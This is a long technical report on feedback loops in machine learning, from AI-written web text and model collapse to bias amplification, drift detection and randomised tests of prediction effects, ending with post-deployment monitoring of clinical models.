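Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, using the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors. A likely reason for the gap is that Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that the detector flagged, without correcting for AI-written pages it missed. The two teams also selected pages differently. Language cannot explain the gap, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

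Both figures describe the whole web, including pages far older than ChatGPT. Among pages published since its release, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on more than a third. Jonas Dolezal and colleagues put the share among newly published websites at roughly 35% by mid-2025, according to drwebdomain.blog's *New Research* (2026). Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported the firm Graphite's finding that new AI-written articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024, and that the two had stayed about equal since.

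If these figures are roughly right, people still write a large part of what enters the archive, which is enough to prevent collapse in Hardt's model. But the average may hide a problem with rare cases. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group and 27.5% in the least central. The two least central groups, which accounted for 79% of the growth since December 2021, consist of sites like those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. Any facts or turns of phrase that appear only on such sites have the least human text to keep them in circulation.

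### Samples and likeliest answers

The drinks models lost variety only by chance. A model that always gives the most likely answer loses it much faster. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) illustrates this with photographs of female healthcare workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors. Nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two groups, so the most accurate model labels every new photograph "nurse" and is right 67% of the time. If users post as many of these labeled photographs as the dataset already holds, nurses make up 83% of the labels in the next training set. A model that answers "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time is right only 56% of the time, but it keeps the proportions the same.

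Taori and Hashimoto call a model faithful if the bias in its outputs is close to the bias in its training data. Let δ be the largest gap between the two. Each round adds m examples with human labels and k with labels from the current model. If the training data settle at an excess bias of b, the model's own excess bias is at most b + δ, and the human labels have none. The balance is then

b = k(b + δ)/(m + k),

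which gives b = kδ/m. The model's excess bias can therefore never exceed

b + δ = δ(m + k)/m.

The limit is 5δ when models supply 80% of new labels and 2δ when they supply half. If δ is small, the limit stays low even when most labels come from models.

The researchers tested this with photographs of people doing things such as cooking. For activities that the dataset associated with women, it labelled 70% of the people female, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. That is a δ of 20 percentage points, so the bound allowed the bias to reach 100%. After 16 rounds, the models predicted "female" 97% of the time when models supplied 80% of the labels, and 95% of the time when they supplied half. Predictions for activities associated with men also became more male. The loop strengthened the correlation between gender and activity, although the human labels added in each round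 never changed.

A different image classifier barely drifted. Half of its pictures showed dogs, and when the model supplied 80% of the labels, the share it called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over about 90 rounds, while its accuracy improved because the dataset was growing. This classifier also gives the most likely answer, but a network that fits every training label, including the unusual ones, tends to label similar new pictures in roughly the same proportions as its training data. Taori and Hashimoto draw this explanation, which is partly conjecture, from earlier work.

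With text, the method of choosing words made a large difference. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, completed sentences from the web, and the number of quotation marks served as a rough sign of repetitive writing. Human completions averaged 0.1 quotation marks. With beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation as a whole, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over the rounds of feedback. With random sampling from the more likely tokens, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Deliberately overtraining the beam-search model lowered its final average to 0.8, but the text became less coherent and the model copied more of its training data.

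Shumailov and colleagues also generated their text with beam search, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled at random, so beam search may have caused some of the damage in the OPT-125m experiment. Random sampling prevents a systematic push towards the majority, but it doesn't prevent chance losses. The drinks models sampled perfectly and still lost "tonic". Old or fresh human data are still necessary to make up for such losses.

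### Groups that vanish over generations

If a minority group is one of the rare cases, its members may be the first to disappear. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied what happens to such groups in chains of image models. In some chains, each classifier learned from the previous classifier's labels. In others, each image generator also learned from the previous generator's images.

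With images of coloured digits, where colour represented a social group, accuracy in the classifier chains fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations, and the gap between the groups in favourable predictions widened. With photographs of celebrity faces, where the groups were men and women, the smaller group's share of the generated images fell to zero within ten generations. It was hard to predict which kind of image would take over. One set of digits converged on a shape like an 8, which happened to belong to the class the researchers had designated as favourable.

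An evaluator could easily miss all of this, because the decline showed up only when the researchers compared each classifier with the original human labels. When they used the previous classifier's labels instead, accuracy was close to 100% and one of their main measures of unfairness was close to zero.

These chains are a harsh test. The first generator of celebrity faces already misrepresented the data, so it did not meet Bertrand and colleagues' condition that the first model be good. Using real data for half of the training set slowed the decline considerably, but it also allowed another feedback loop, in which people whom the model serves badly drop out of the real data, as in Hashimoto and colleagues' work on user retention.

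Wyllie and colleagues also tried choosing training examples so that every combination of group and label appeared about equally often. This reduced unfairness with the digits and the celebrity faces. It did not help with a dataset covering seven racial categories, because the first generator produced too few usable faces from six of them for resampling to balance the groups.

### Essays that people write with AI

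All of these results treat human data as fixed, which Taori and Hashimoto list as a limitation of their work. If people start to write like the models they use, new human text contains less independent information than it seems to. Suppose half of new text is human, and human writing has moved 20% of the way towards the model's. The independent share in Hardt's formula is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, and errors fade more slowly.

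The clearest evidence concerns text that people write with a model's help. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 participants, chosen at random, access to the language model GPT-4o mini, and the other 45 wrote alone. Of those with access, 28 used the model little or not at all to write the text, and the rest relied on it heavily.

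Essays that took no side were 68.9% more common among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs. Light users' essays resembled those of people without access.

The finding on neutral stance is weaker than the random assignment suggests. The researchers randomised access to the model, but participants decided how heavily to use it, and people with no firm opinion about money may be more inclined to let a model write for them. The groups were also small, and another language model classified the essays' positions.

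A second part of the study avoids this problem by comparing how students and language models revised the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after an expert commented on them. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to three recent language models. The models made larger changes than the students and all moved the essays in a similar direction, while the students' changes varied widely. On a numerical measure of meaning, the models' versions were unlike any of the students' essays. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and added many adjectives.

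Even when asked to correct only the grammar, a model could alter an argument. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. The model kept the conclusion but reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

AI text can also affect decisions. A detector classified 21% of about 75,000 peer reviews at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026 as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that had each received one human review and one AI review. The AI reviews gave scores one point higher on average and focused less on clarity and significance. Because each pair of reviews covered the same paper, differences in paper quality cannot explain the gap.

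### What people say and judge on their own

A person who accepts a model's edits may not have learned to write like the model. Evidence of lasting influence has to come from what people write without its help, and there is much less evidence of this kind.

Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes were about twice as frequent on the web in 2026 as in 2023, and that the frequency of words such as "delve" and "testament" had more than doubled. But their counts combine AI-written pages with human ones, so the increase could come entirely from the AI-written pages.

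Speech is a better test, because people usually talk without a model at hand. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yakura and others as evidence that people have begun to adopt the models' habits when they speak. But some public speech is scripted, and a model may have drafted the script, so spontaneous conversation would be more convincing evidence.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on unaided judgement. In one task, people looked at groups of faces and judged whether they were on average more happy or more sad. They leaned slightly towards "sad", and an AI system trained on their answers leaned further. New participants then did the task, answering each time before they saw the system's answer. Over many trials, these first answers also shifted towards "sad".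 The shift was larger than when people interacted with other people.

Unlike the essay study, this experiment follows a bias from people to a model and back to people. Participants made quick judgements of ambiguous pictures, with little other information to rely on. Firmly held opinions may be harder to change.

If people do pick up the models' habits, the web estimates will become less certain too. Detectors look for those habits, so they would flag more text that people wrote alone. Visokay and colleagues estimated their detectors' false-alarm rates largely from pages published before 2022, when almost all text was written by humans. Their method allows for some change since then, but the later archive has no comparable set of pages that are almost certainly free of AI text.

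## Telling model-made drift from other drift

An organisation can compare today's data with its records from before it deployed a model, just as researchers use old web pages as a baseline for detecting AI text. Any difference may come from the model or from something else that has changed since.

### What ordinary drift detectors compare

Most drift detectors compare a recent window of data with an earlier reference window and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. *STUDD* (2021) distinguishes fixed reference windows from those that slide forward with the recent window. A sliding reference suits data that are always changing, but a slow feedback loop may alter both windows so gradually that they never differ enough to raise an alarm.

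Some drift detectors compare the model's inputs or scores between two time windows, using data that are available immediately. They often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two windows' cumulative distributions. Other detectors track the model's error rate, which can't be calculated until outcomes are known.

*DriftGAN* (2024) calls the Drift Detection Method (DDM) one of the earliest detectors to use outcomes. DDM tracks the error rate p over the n cases so far and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/n), and stores their values from the point where p + s was lowest. In its usual form, DDM issues a warning when p + s exceeds the stored p by two stored standard errors, and declares drift at three.

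Suppose the navigation app's jam forecasts have been wrong on 20% of 400 evenings, so s is 2 percentage points. The warning threshold is 24% and the drift threshold is 26%. Most of the town starts using the app, and half of its forecasts are wrong from then on. If errors occur at that average rate, DDM issues a warning after 29 evenings and declares drift after 62. Roadworks that had the same effect on jams would trigger the same alarm on the same evening.

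| Change | Inputs | Error rate | Alarm from comparing inputs | Alarm from DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam forecasts divert traffic | Unchanged | 20% to 50% | No | Yes |
| Roadworks have the same effect on jams | Unchanged | 20% to 50% | No | Yes |
| The app pre-selects drivers' routes | Unchanged | 40% to 10% | No | No |
| More commuters leave work early | More light evenings | Stays at 20% | Yes | No |

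Neither detector reacts to the pre-selected routes, because the inputs stay the same and DDM detects only rising errors, which this loop reduces. The early commuters set off an alarm even though they don't harm the forecasts.

### What an alarm leaves open

*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) measured this mismatch on radio signals, which do not react to predictions. A detector that compared inputs raised alarms on 43% of windows recorded under one harmless change in conditions, but on only 13% of windows in which the model's estimates had become much worse. A model can also fail for one group while its average performance stays steady. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes a test that searches for such groups, which earlier tests were not designed to find.

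Even the measured size of a change depends on where the analyst divides the data. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) gives an example in which an average climbs steadily from 0 to 10. If an analyst cuts the record in half, as many detectors do, the averages of the two halves differ by only 5. A cut near either end represents one of the two distributions well and the other badly. Choosing the right cut requires knowing when and how the process changed, and real datasets rarely include that information.

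Better predictions after a drift alarm do not prove that the alarm was right. In one test on electricity prices, a simple classifier predicted 76.3% of price movements correctly. Resetting it whenever the drift detector DDM declared drift raised this to 82.4%. But always predicting that the last price movement would repeat scored 84.8%. Much of the benefit of resetting may therefore come from relying on recent data, which any frequent reset would make the classifier do.

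*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, reports that every detector can identify when drift occurred, but very few can identify how or where. Identifying the cause is even harder. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer show in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) that a process has drift exactly when its data and the time of collection are statistically dependent, and detectors look for this dependence. Drift is model-made only if the data depend on the model's predictions, and comparing data from different dates cannot separate the effect of launching a model from the effects of other changes around the same time.

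### Different causes, the same trace

Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, classify drift by the part of the causal system that changes. They represent the system as a set of equations, each computing one variable from its direct causes and random noise. The table applies their five types to River Road and summarises the effects they found in simulations.

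| Type of drift | What changes | On River Road | Inputs | Estimated link to outcome | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | A variable with no causes inside the system | More commuters leave early | Change | Changes | Low to moderate |
| Endogenous | How a variable responds to its causes | New traffic lights alter the 5:00 reading | Change | Changes | Moderate to high |
| Confounder | A common cause of feature and outcome | A wet autumn slows traffic all evening | Change | Changes | Moderate |
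| Target | How the outcome responds to its causes | Roadworks close a lane | No change | Changes | Moderate to high |
| Structural | Which variables affect which | The app's forecasts begin to affect jams | Varies | Varies | Varies |

"Endogenous" means something different here than in Fybish and Susnjak's review, where it refers to model-made drift. Barboza and colleagues did not simulate a deployed model. By their definitions, deploying one would count as structural drift because it adds the prediction to the causes of the outcome. Structural drift does not always leave the same trace.

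The simulations used streams of 20,000 cases with a change every 2,000. Barboza and colleagues conclude that combining all three measures can distinguish the types of drift. Their summary only partly supports this, because exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift change the first two measures in the same direction and the ranges for accuracy overlap. An analyst working with real data would also not know the true causes in advance.

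Confounder drift is especially easy to mistake for an effect of the model. Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points for every patient. Severely ill patients recover 30% of the time without it and 40% with it, and 80% of them receive it. Mildly ill patients recover 80% of the time without it and 90% with it, and 20% of them receive it. If half of all patients are severely ill, 50% of treated patients recover, compared with 70% of untreated ones. If the severely ill share falls to a tenth, 75% of treated patients recover, compared with 79% of untreated ones. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 4, although the treatment and the doctors' decisions have not changed. A hospital that had introduced a model to guide treatment in the meantime might wrongly credit the model.

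### Why random variation identifies the model's effect

A model computes its predictions from features, so people with high predictions differ from people with low ones even if the predictions have no effect. An experimenter can separate the predictions' effect from these existing differences by randomizing part of each prediction, because the random part is unrelated to other causes such as roadworks, the weather or a patient's health. If cases that randomly received higher predictions later differ from the rest by more than chance would explain, the predictions caused the difference.

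Both groups are also observed over the same period, so outside drift affects them alike. This matters because, as Lee and Zrnic observe, real drift is rarely caused by the model alone. In the earlier coin example, a small outside change in μ raised the feedback estimate from successive retrainings from 0.2 to 0.7. If the forecaster instead uses θ = 0.2 for a random half of the tosses and θ = 0.3 for the other half, the links in the two halves are μ + 0.04 and μ + 0.06. Dividing their difference, 0.02, by the difference in θ, 0.1, gives 0.2, however μ has changed.

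### Small random noise

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) turned this idea into a method for large systems in which many models feed one another. In one of its examples, a search engine predicts which results are news. If it displays those results more prominently, they attract more clicks, which the model treats as a sign of news. In a large system, there may be no one who knows every path such feedback can take.

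The method adds a small random number, ν, to each prediction before the system uses it. If feedback is linear with strength β, the next prediction for the same case changes by βν. An engineer can therefore estimate β by regressing the next predictions on the noise:

β = Cov(next prediction, ν)/Var(ν).

The standard error is the standard deviation of tomorrow's predictions divided by σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of cases. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has one of 0.1, then 100,000 cases give a standard error of about 0.03. The engineer can reduce it by first subtracting the part of tomorrow's prediction that can be predicted from today's. If today's prediction accounts for 90% of the variation in tomorrow's, the standard error falls to 0.01, as it would with ten times as many cases.

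Wager and colleagues extended the method to curved feedback and sudden jumps, and tested it offline on a classifier in use at a search engine. They took about 100,000 records from the engine's logs and used half of them to simulate feedback, with rules that sometimes raised a feature's value after a positive prediction. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, including a jump at the point where predictions turned positive, though the fit was imperfect. This is encouraging because the simulated rules broke the method's assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. Since the feedback was simulated, the test does not show how much feedback the search engine really had.

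Small noise barely disturbs a service, but it reveals only the effects of small changes. If a hospital acts when a patient's score passes a cutoff, the noise changes treatment only for patients near that cutoff. The method also detects only effects on the model's later predictions, so it can miss changes in outcomes that leave those predictions the same. For example, an alert can save a patient's life without changing any feature the model will use next time.

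### An alternating checkerboard

The method in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) is much more intrusive. It looks for changes in which cases arrive, such as an increase in loan applications from people similar to those a lender has approved. It divides a feature into bands and gives them alternating labels regardless of the truth. For example, it might assign 1 to everyone with a positive value and 0 to everyone with a negative value. The labels swap every 1,000 cases.

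If predictions attract similar cases, correctly labelled cases should become more common relative to incorrectly labelled ones during each period. The method tests for this by comparing the first 100 cases of each period with the last 100. Drift from other causes is not expected to follow the swaps, so it should not usually cause an alarm, but it can if cases happen to move from one band to the next within a period.

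In simulations of 100,000 cases, the checkerboard usually detected strong feedback. When there was no feedback, it raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the setting. The researchers consider this low, but they set the test's error rate at 1%, which should produce false alarms in only about 2% of runs even with a separate test for each of two classes. A single alarm is therefore weaker evidence of feedback than the 1% error rate implies.

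In the same simulations, DDM missed the feedback in every scenario because the loops did not raise the error rate and sometimes lowered it. ADWIN, a detector that compares windows of varying size, found all but the weakest feedback when paired with a model that caused it, and did better than the checkerboard. But ADWIN would also react to outside drift and could not tell it from feedback.

Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real dataset with known feedback, so they added feedback to three existing ones. The checkerboard worked well on the loan and drinking-water data, except when feedback was very weak. It failed on the card fraud data, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. Detection also became harder when an ordinary model handled some of the cases, because that model could stabilize the data, leaving no drift to detect. The method therefore works best early and when it labels every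 case itself, without regard to the true labels.

### Random predictions before deployment

Gower-Winter and Krempl test for an effect on outcomes before anyone has trained a model. Their method, OPAB (Outcome Performativity A/B Detection), gives each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by the toss of a fair coin, waits for the outcome, and compares the outcome rates of the two groups with a chi-squared test. If the rates are a₀ and a₁, and each group has N cases, the average counts give a test statistic of

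χ² = 2N(a₀ − a₁)²/[2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²].

A result is significant at the 5% level if χ² reaches 3.841. Setting the statistic equal to this threshold and solving for N gives

N = 3.841 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²]/[2(a₀ − a₁)²].

For outcome rates of 10% and 15%, the fraction is 0.4375/0.005 = 87.5, so N is about 336. For rates of 10% and 11%, N is about 7,200. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it requires roughly four times as many cases.

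These numbers are too small for a reliable test. The statistic would just reach the threshold if the counts were exactly average, but real counts vary, so it will fall short in about half of all experiments. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect, which requires about twice as many cases.

| Outcome rates in the two groups | Cases per group, OPAB formula | Cases per group, 80% power |
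|---|---|---|
| 25% and 50% | 29 | 58 |
| 10% and 15% | 336 | 686 |
| 10% and 11% | 7,200 | 14,750 |

The first row has the same rates as the flagged patients in the earlier sepsis example, with and without treatment. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that are too small to detect with the available number of cases. With 1,000 cases per group and a rate of 10% in one group, OPAB would more than half the time miss a difference of less than about 2.8 percentage points.

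They knew of no dataset made to study such effects, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a significant effect on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. An item's position is also not quite a prediction, so the result demonstrates the test more than it establishes anything about predictive models.

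A negative result from OPAB does not rule out feedback. If a prediction raises the outcome rate by 5 points for half the cases and lowers it by 5 for the other half, the groups have equal rates and the test detects no effect. Outcomes that take years to appear would also delay the result.

### The cost of random predictions

Random predictions affect outcomes only if people act on them. A doctor who knew that a forecast of death was random would ignore it, and the experiment would not measure the effect of predictions. For the experiment to work, doctors would have to be misled or agree in advance to act on random predictions, and some patients would lose a treatment that might have saved them.

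Studying a weaker effect harms a smaller share of participants but more people in total, because the study needs many more participants. Suppose the outcome is a serious illness and the researchers plan for 80% power. If the illness rates in the two groups are 25% and 50%, the worse-off group has about 15 extra cases. With rates of 10% and 15% it has 34, and with 10% and 11% it has nearly 150. Leaving an effect undetected could still do more damage in the long run, since one percentage point among 100,000 patients a year is 1,000 illnesses.

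Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if an effect is too subtle to detect with an acceptable experiment, it may be inappropriate to use a predictive model in that field at all, unless the question can be settled without experiments. That rule would be demanding for medicine, but hospitals can run gentler experiments. They can show genuine scores to randomly selected clinical teams, as the trial of the CONCERN warning system did. Nobody receives a false prediction, and comparing the teams still measures how the scores affect patients. Small random changes near a cutoff are also easier to defend than randomizing decisions for all patients, because they affect only patients for whom the decision was already close.

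In lending, random predictions could mean random interest rates. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) note in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that regulatory requirements on lenders currently prevent researchers from observing such an experiment. Lenders have sometimes approved applicants at random, as Monedo did in Spain, which gives people loans they would not otherwise have received. Randomly raising interest rates, however, makes borrowers pay more for the sake of the lender's research, and may cause the defaults that the lender wants to study.

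### Learning from predictions already made

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang ask what an organisation can learn without experiments from records of its predictions, features and outcomes. The obvious approach is to train a second model that predicts the outcome from the features and the first model's prediction. The organisation could then enter a proposed model's predictions into the second model to see what outcomes to expect.

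This generally fails if the first model always gives the same prediction for the same features. In the coin example with θ = 0.2, the link between X and heads in the data is 0.24. The same data could come from μ = 0.2 with ε = 0.2, from μ = 0.24 with no feedback, or from μ = 0.1 with ε = 0.7. Under a new model with θ = 0.5, the coin would land heads 80%, 74% or 95% of the time, respectively, when X = 1. More data of the same kind would not help to choose between these explanations.

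The researchers proved that any of three conditions can solve the problem:

- The predictions contain some randomness, for instance because the organisation adds noise to protect privacy. The data can then support conclusions about a new model as long as its predictions for each kind of person fall within the range that the old model tried.
- The first model is more complex than the direct link between features and outcome. If that link is a straight line and the model's predictions follow a curve, any matching curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions.
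- The predictions fall into separate classes, such as "approve" and "refuse", while everything else that affects the outcome changes smoothly. A sudden jump in outcomes at the cutoff then reveals the effect of the prediction.

Randomness is the safest of the three conditions. The other two also require the effects of the features and the prediction to add together without influencing each other. If the effect of a refusal depends on the applicant's income, a comparison at the cutoff is valid only for applicants close to it. The data also cannot confirm that the direct link is a straight line, because the method is meant to separate that link from the model's effect.

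Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the approach on census data about income, with simulated effects of predictions added. When one of the conditions held, a model that included the old predictions as a feature stayed accurate after a new predictor came into use. When none held, including them made the results worse. The method also assumes that predictions do not change people's features and that one person's prediction does not affect another's outcome, so it would not suit the navigation app. The researchers recommend using it to guide small updates rather than large changes. It can be used only if the organisation has kept its old predictions.

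### Measuring a platform's power to steer

So far, an organisation has been testing its own model. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure that outsiders can use as well. Let z(u) be some fact about user u under the platform's current system, such as which link the user clicks, and let z_f(u) be the same fact if the platform switched to system f. Performative power is the largest average change that the platform could cause by choosing among a given set of systems:

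P = max over f of the average over u of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)].

Finding the maximum effect would require testing every system in the set, but the effect of any one of them gives a lower limit. In a theoretical market, a monopoly that can personalise its decisions has the most power, while competition between two firms with interchangeable services can reduce that power to zero. A firm with little power gains almost nothing from trying to steer people and may as well fit its model to the data it has.

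In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured such a lower limit for Google without the company's involvement. They wrote a browser extension called Powermeter, which 85 volunteers installed. Whenever a volunteer searched, the extension took about 40 milliseconds to put the page into a randomly chosen arrangement before it appeared. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the websites visited. Over five months it collected 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers used 45,625.

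The top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result. Moving it down two places lowered its share by 27 percentage points. Google's performative power over clicks on the top result is therefore at least 0.27, if the possible systems include one that makes this change. On pages with shopping boxes, adding advertisements and boxes and moving the top result down one place together reduced its clicks by 66%.

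In every arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. Training a ranking system on those clicks would have reinforced whichever of these orders it had used, so all were close to stable in the sense of performative prediction. The random swaps also showed that position was not the only influence, since Google's original top result received more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there.

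The researchers contacted the volunteers personally, so the volunteers may not represent all users. However, the European Commission reported a similar effect for a two-place move in its antitrust case about Google's shopping service. The volunteer experiment measured immediate reactions and does not show how rankings would change if Google retrained its system on the altered clicks. It also depended on changes small enough that people would keep searching as usual. The Commission's own experiment on Bing ended after a week because users were sensitive to the poorer results.

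## Monitoring and retraining without being misled

Once people act on a model's predictions, falling accuracy can mean that the model is failing or that it is helping. A new model trained on the resulting records can also be worse than the old one. The people responsible for a model therefore need to decide what it should predict before they measure its accuracy or retrain it.

Suppose a drug halves the risk of nausea after surgery, and certain patients have an 80% risk without it. Before the hospital had a model, clinicians gave the drug to half of these patients, and 60% of the group had nausea. Now a model flags all of them, 90% get the drug, and 44% have nausea. A model could correctly estimate any of four risks for these patients: 80% without the drug, 40% with it, 60% under the old routine, or 44% under the new one.

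### Choosing a target

One option is to predict what would happen if nobody acted on the model. This can mean the patient's risk with no treatment at all (80%) or with usual care but no model (60%). Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, choose usual care, because clinicians without a score still treat patients on their own judgement. Anyone reading the score needs to know which of these risks it predicts. If a clinician saw a predicted risk of 60% under usual care and took it as a reason to withhold the drug, the patient's risk would be higher than 60%.

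A model can instead predict the risk under each possible action, here 80% and 40%. The difference shows how much the drug helps. A single risk can't show this, as in the earlier example of patients who needed ECMO. But each patient either gets the drug or doesn't, so the records contain only one of the two outcomes for each patient.

The hospital may care most about benefit to patients. If nothing else changed, the model cut nausea in this group from 60% to 44%. Even a perfectly accurate score would not have reduced nausea if nobody had read it. Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, recommend monitoring practical usefulness and effects on patients as well as statistical performance. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations, because if they usually do, apparent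 inaccuracy may be a sign of success. Measuring the benefit itself requires a comparison with similar patients treated without the model.

The 44% is a poor target because it stays correct only while clinicians respond to the score as they do now. Showing them 44% instead of 80% could change that response.

### Why the usual measures mislead

Hospitals often judge a model by its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and its negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who don't. The table extends the nausea example to 1,200 patients, with clinicians who mostly follow the model but also treat some patients it did not flag.

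| Risk without the drug | Flagged | Patients | Given the drug | Would fall ill if nobody got it | Actually fall ill | Untreated patients who fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | 200 | 180 | 160 | 88 | 16 of 20 |
| 60% | Yes | 200 | 100 | 120 | 90 | 60 of 100 |
| 30% | No | 400 | 200 | 120 | 90 | 60 of 200 |
| 10% | No | 400 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 of 400 |

If no one received the drug, the model would have a PPV of 70% (280 of 400) and an NPV of 80% (640 of 800). The raw records give a PPV of 44.5% and an NPV of 83.8%. The drug lowers the measured PPV by preventing illness among flagged patients, and raises the measured NPV by preventing it among unflagged patients. In the earlier sepsis example, the NPV did not change because clinicians treated only flagged patients.

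Excluding everyone who got the drug helps with only part of the problem. Among untreated patients, the PPV is 63.3% and the NPV is 83.3%. Clinicians treated the riskier patients in both groups, so the untreated patients are at lower risk than the groups they came from.

A hospital may drop a useful model because the raw PPV is misleadingly low, or miss a real decline because the raw NPV is misleadingly high. The true NPV could fall by more than three percentage points before the raw NPV dropped to the 80% that the hospital expected.

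### Reweighting by the chance of treatment

Statisticians can use inverse weighting to correct the figures for untreated patients, as they can for patrol records. Each untreated patient counts as 1/p patients, where p is the chance that a similar patient goes untreated.

In the highest-risk group p is 0.1, so each of the 20 untreated patients counts as ten, and the 16 who fell ill count as 160. In the next group p is 0.5, so the 60 who fell ill count as 120. The reweighted PPV is (160 + 120)/400, or 70%, which is correct. The same calculation gives an NPV of 80%.

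The method becomes unreliable when clinicians treat nearly everyone the model flags. If they gave the drug to 99% of the highest-risk group, only two patients would remain untreated, and each would count as 100 patients. With the other group as before, the estimated PPV would be 80% if both fell ill, 55% if one did and 30% if neither did. If clinicians treated the whole group, there would be no untreated patients to reweight. Clinicians are more likely to treat nearly everyone flagged when the model is more accurate, because they have more reason to follow it.

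Reweighting also fails if clinicians act on information that isn't in the records. Suppose the patients at 60% risk are an even mix of people with a history of travel sickness, whose risk is 80%, and people without one, whose risk is 40%. If clinicians ask about travel sickness and treat exactly those who report it, the untreated patients have a risk of 40%. Doubling their weight still gives 40%, and the estimated PPV falls to 60%. A larger sample would not correct this error.

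### Three standards for one model

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) worked through these choices in *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, using a hypothetical model of nausea after surgery. The model predicts each patient's risk with and without an anti-nausea drug. In causal inference notation, Y(1) is the outcome the patient would have with the drug and Y(0) is the outcome without it. The hospital sees only one of these potential outcomes for each patient.

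They compared three standards that the model might have to meet:

- **Average:** PPV and NPV, calculated separately for the potential outcomes with and without the drug, stay above set thresholds.
- **Subgroup:** PPV and NPV stay above set thresholds in every group on a list drawn up in advance.
- **No overconfidence:** no patient's predicted risk is more extreme than the true risk by more than a small tolerance, δ.

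A prediction is "more extreme" if it is above 50% and too high, or below 50% and too low. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, predicting 90% for a patient whose risk is 80% breaks the standard, as does predicting 10% when the risk is 20%, but predicting 80% when the risk is 90% does not. This is the strictest of the three standards, so a violation may involve only a very small group of patients, or a flaw the model had from the start.

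A hospital can check these standards using its ordinary records, in which clinicians decide who gets the drug, or by randomising treatment. If it randomises, the chance of treatment is known for every patient, and clinicians' unrecorded reasons no longer affect who gets the drug. Randomising would be unacceptable for many conditions, but Feng and colleagues think hospitals might agree to it for nausea, which is not life-threatening.

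Ordinary records have other weaknesses. Staff may consult the model only for difficult cases, or may record nausea more often in patients the model rated high-risk. An expert panel that judged each case the same way would avoid this uneven recording, but reweighting for treatment would not.

### A chart with an alarm limit

Feng and colleagues used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method from industrial quality control, to check a standard continuously. Suppose the hospital requires an NPV of 80%, and no unflagged patient gets the drug. Each unflagged patient who falls ill adds 0.8 to a running sum, and each who stays well subtracts 0.2. On average, the sum stays level at an NPV of exactly 80% and rises by 0.1 per patient at 70%.

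Nobody knows in advance when a decline will start, so the chart shows the largest sum over all possible starting points:

C(t) = max over s of [(c − vₛ) + … + (c − vₜ)].

Here c is the required share of correct predictions, and v is 1 for a patient whose prediction was right and 0 otherwise. An alarm sounds when C(t) exceeds a limit. To set the limit, an analyst simulates many series in which the model barely meets the standard and chooses a value that C(t) exceeds in few of them.

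If the hospital accepts a 10% chance of any false alarm across 4,000 unflagged patients, a constant limit would be about 50. The chart would take roughly 500 patients to climb from zero to that limit if NPV fell to 70%, and about 250 if it fell to 60%. A lower limit would give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

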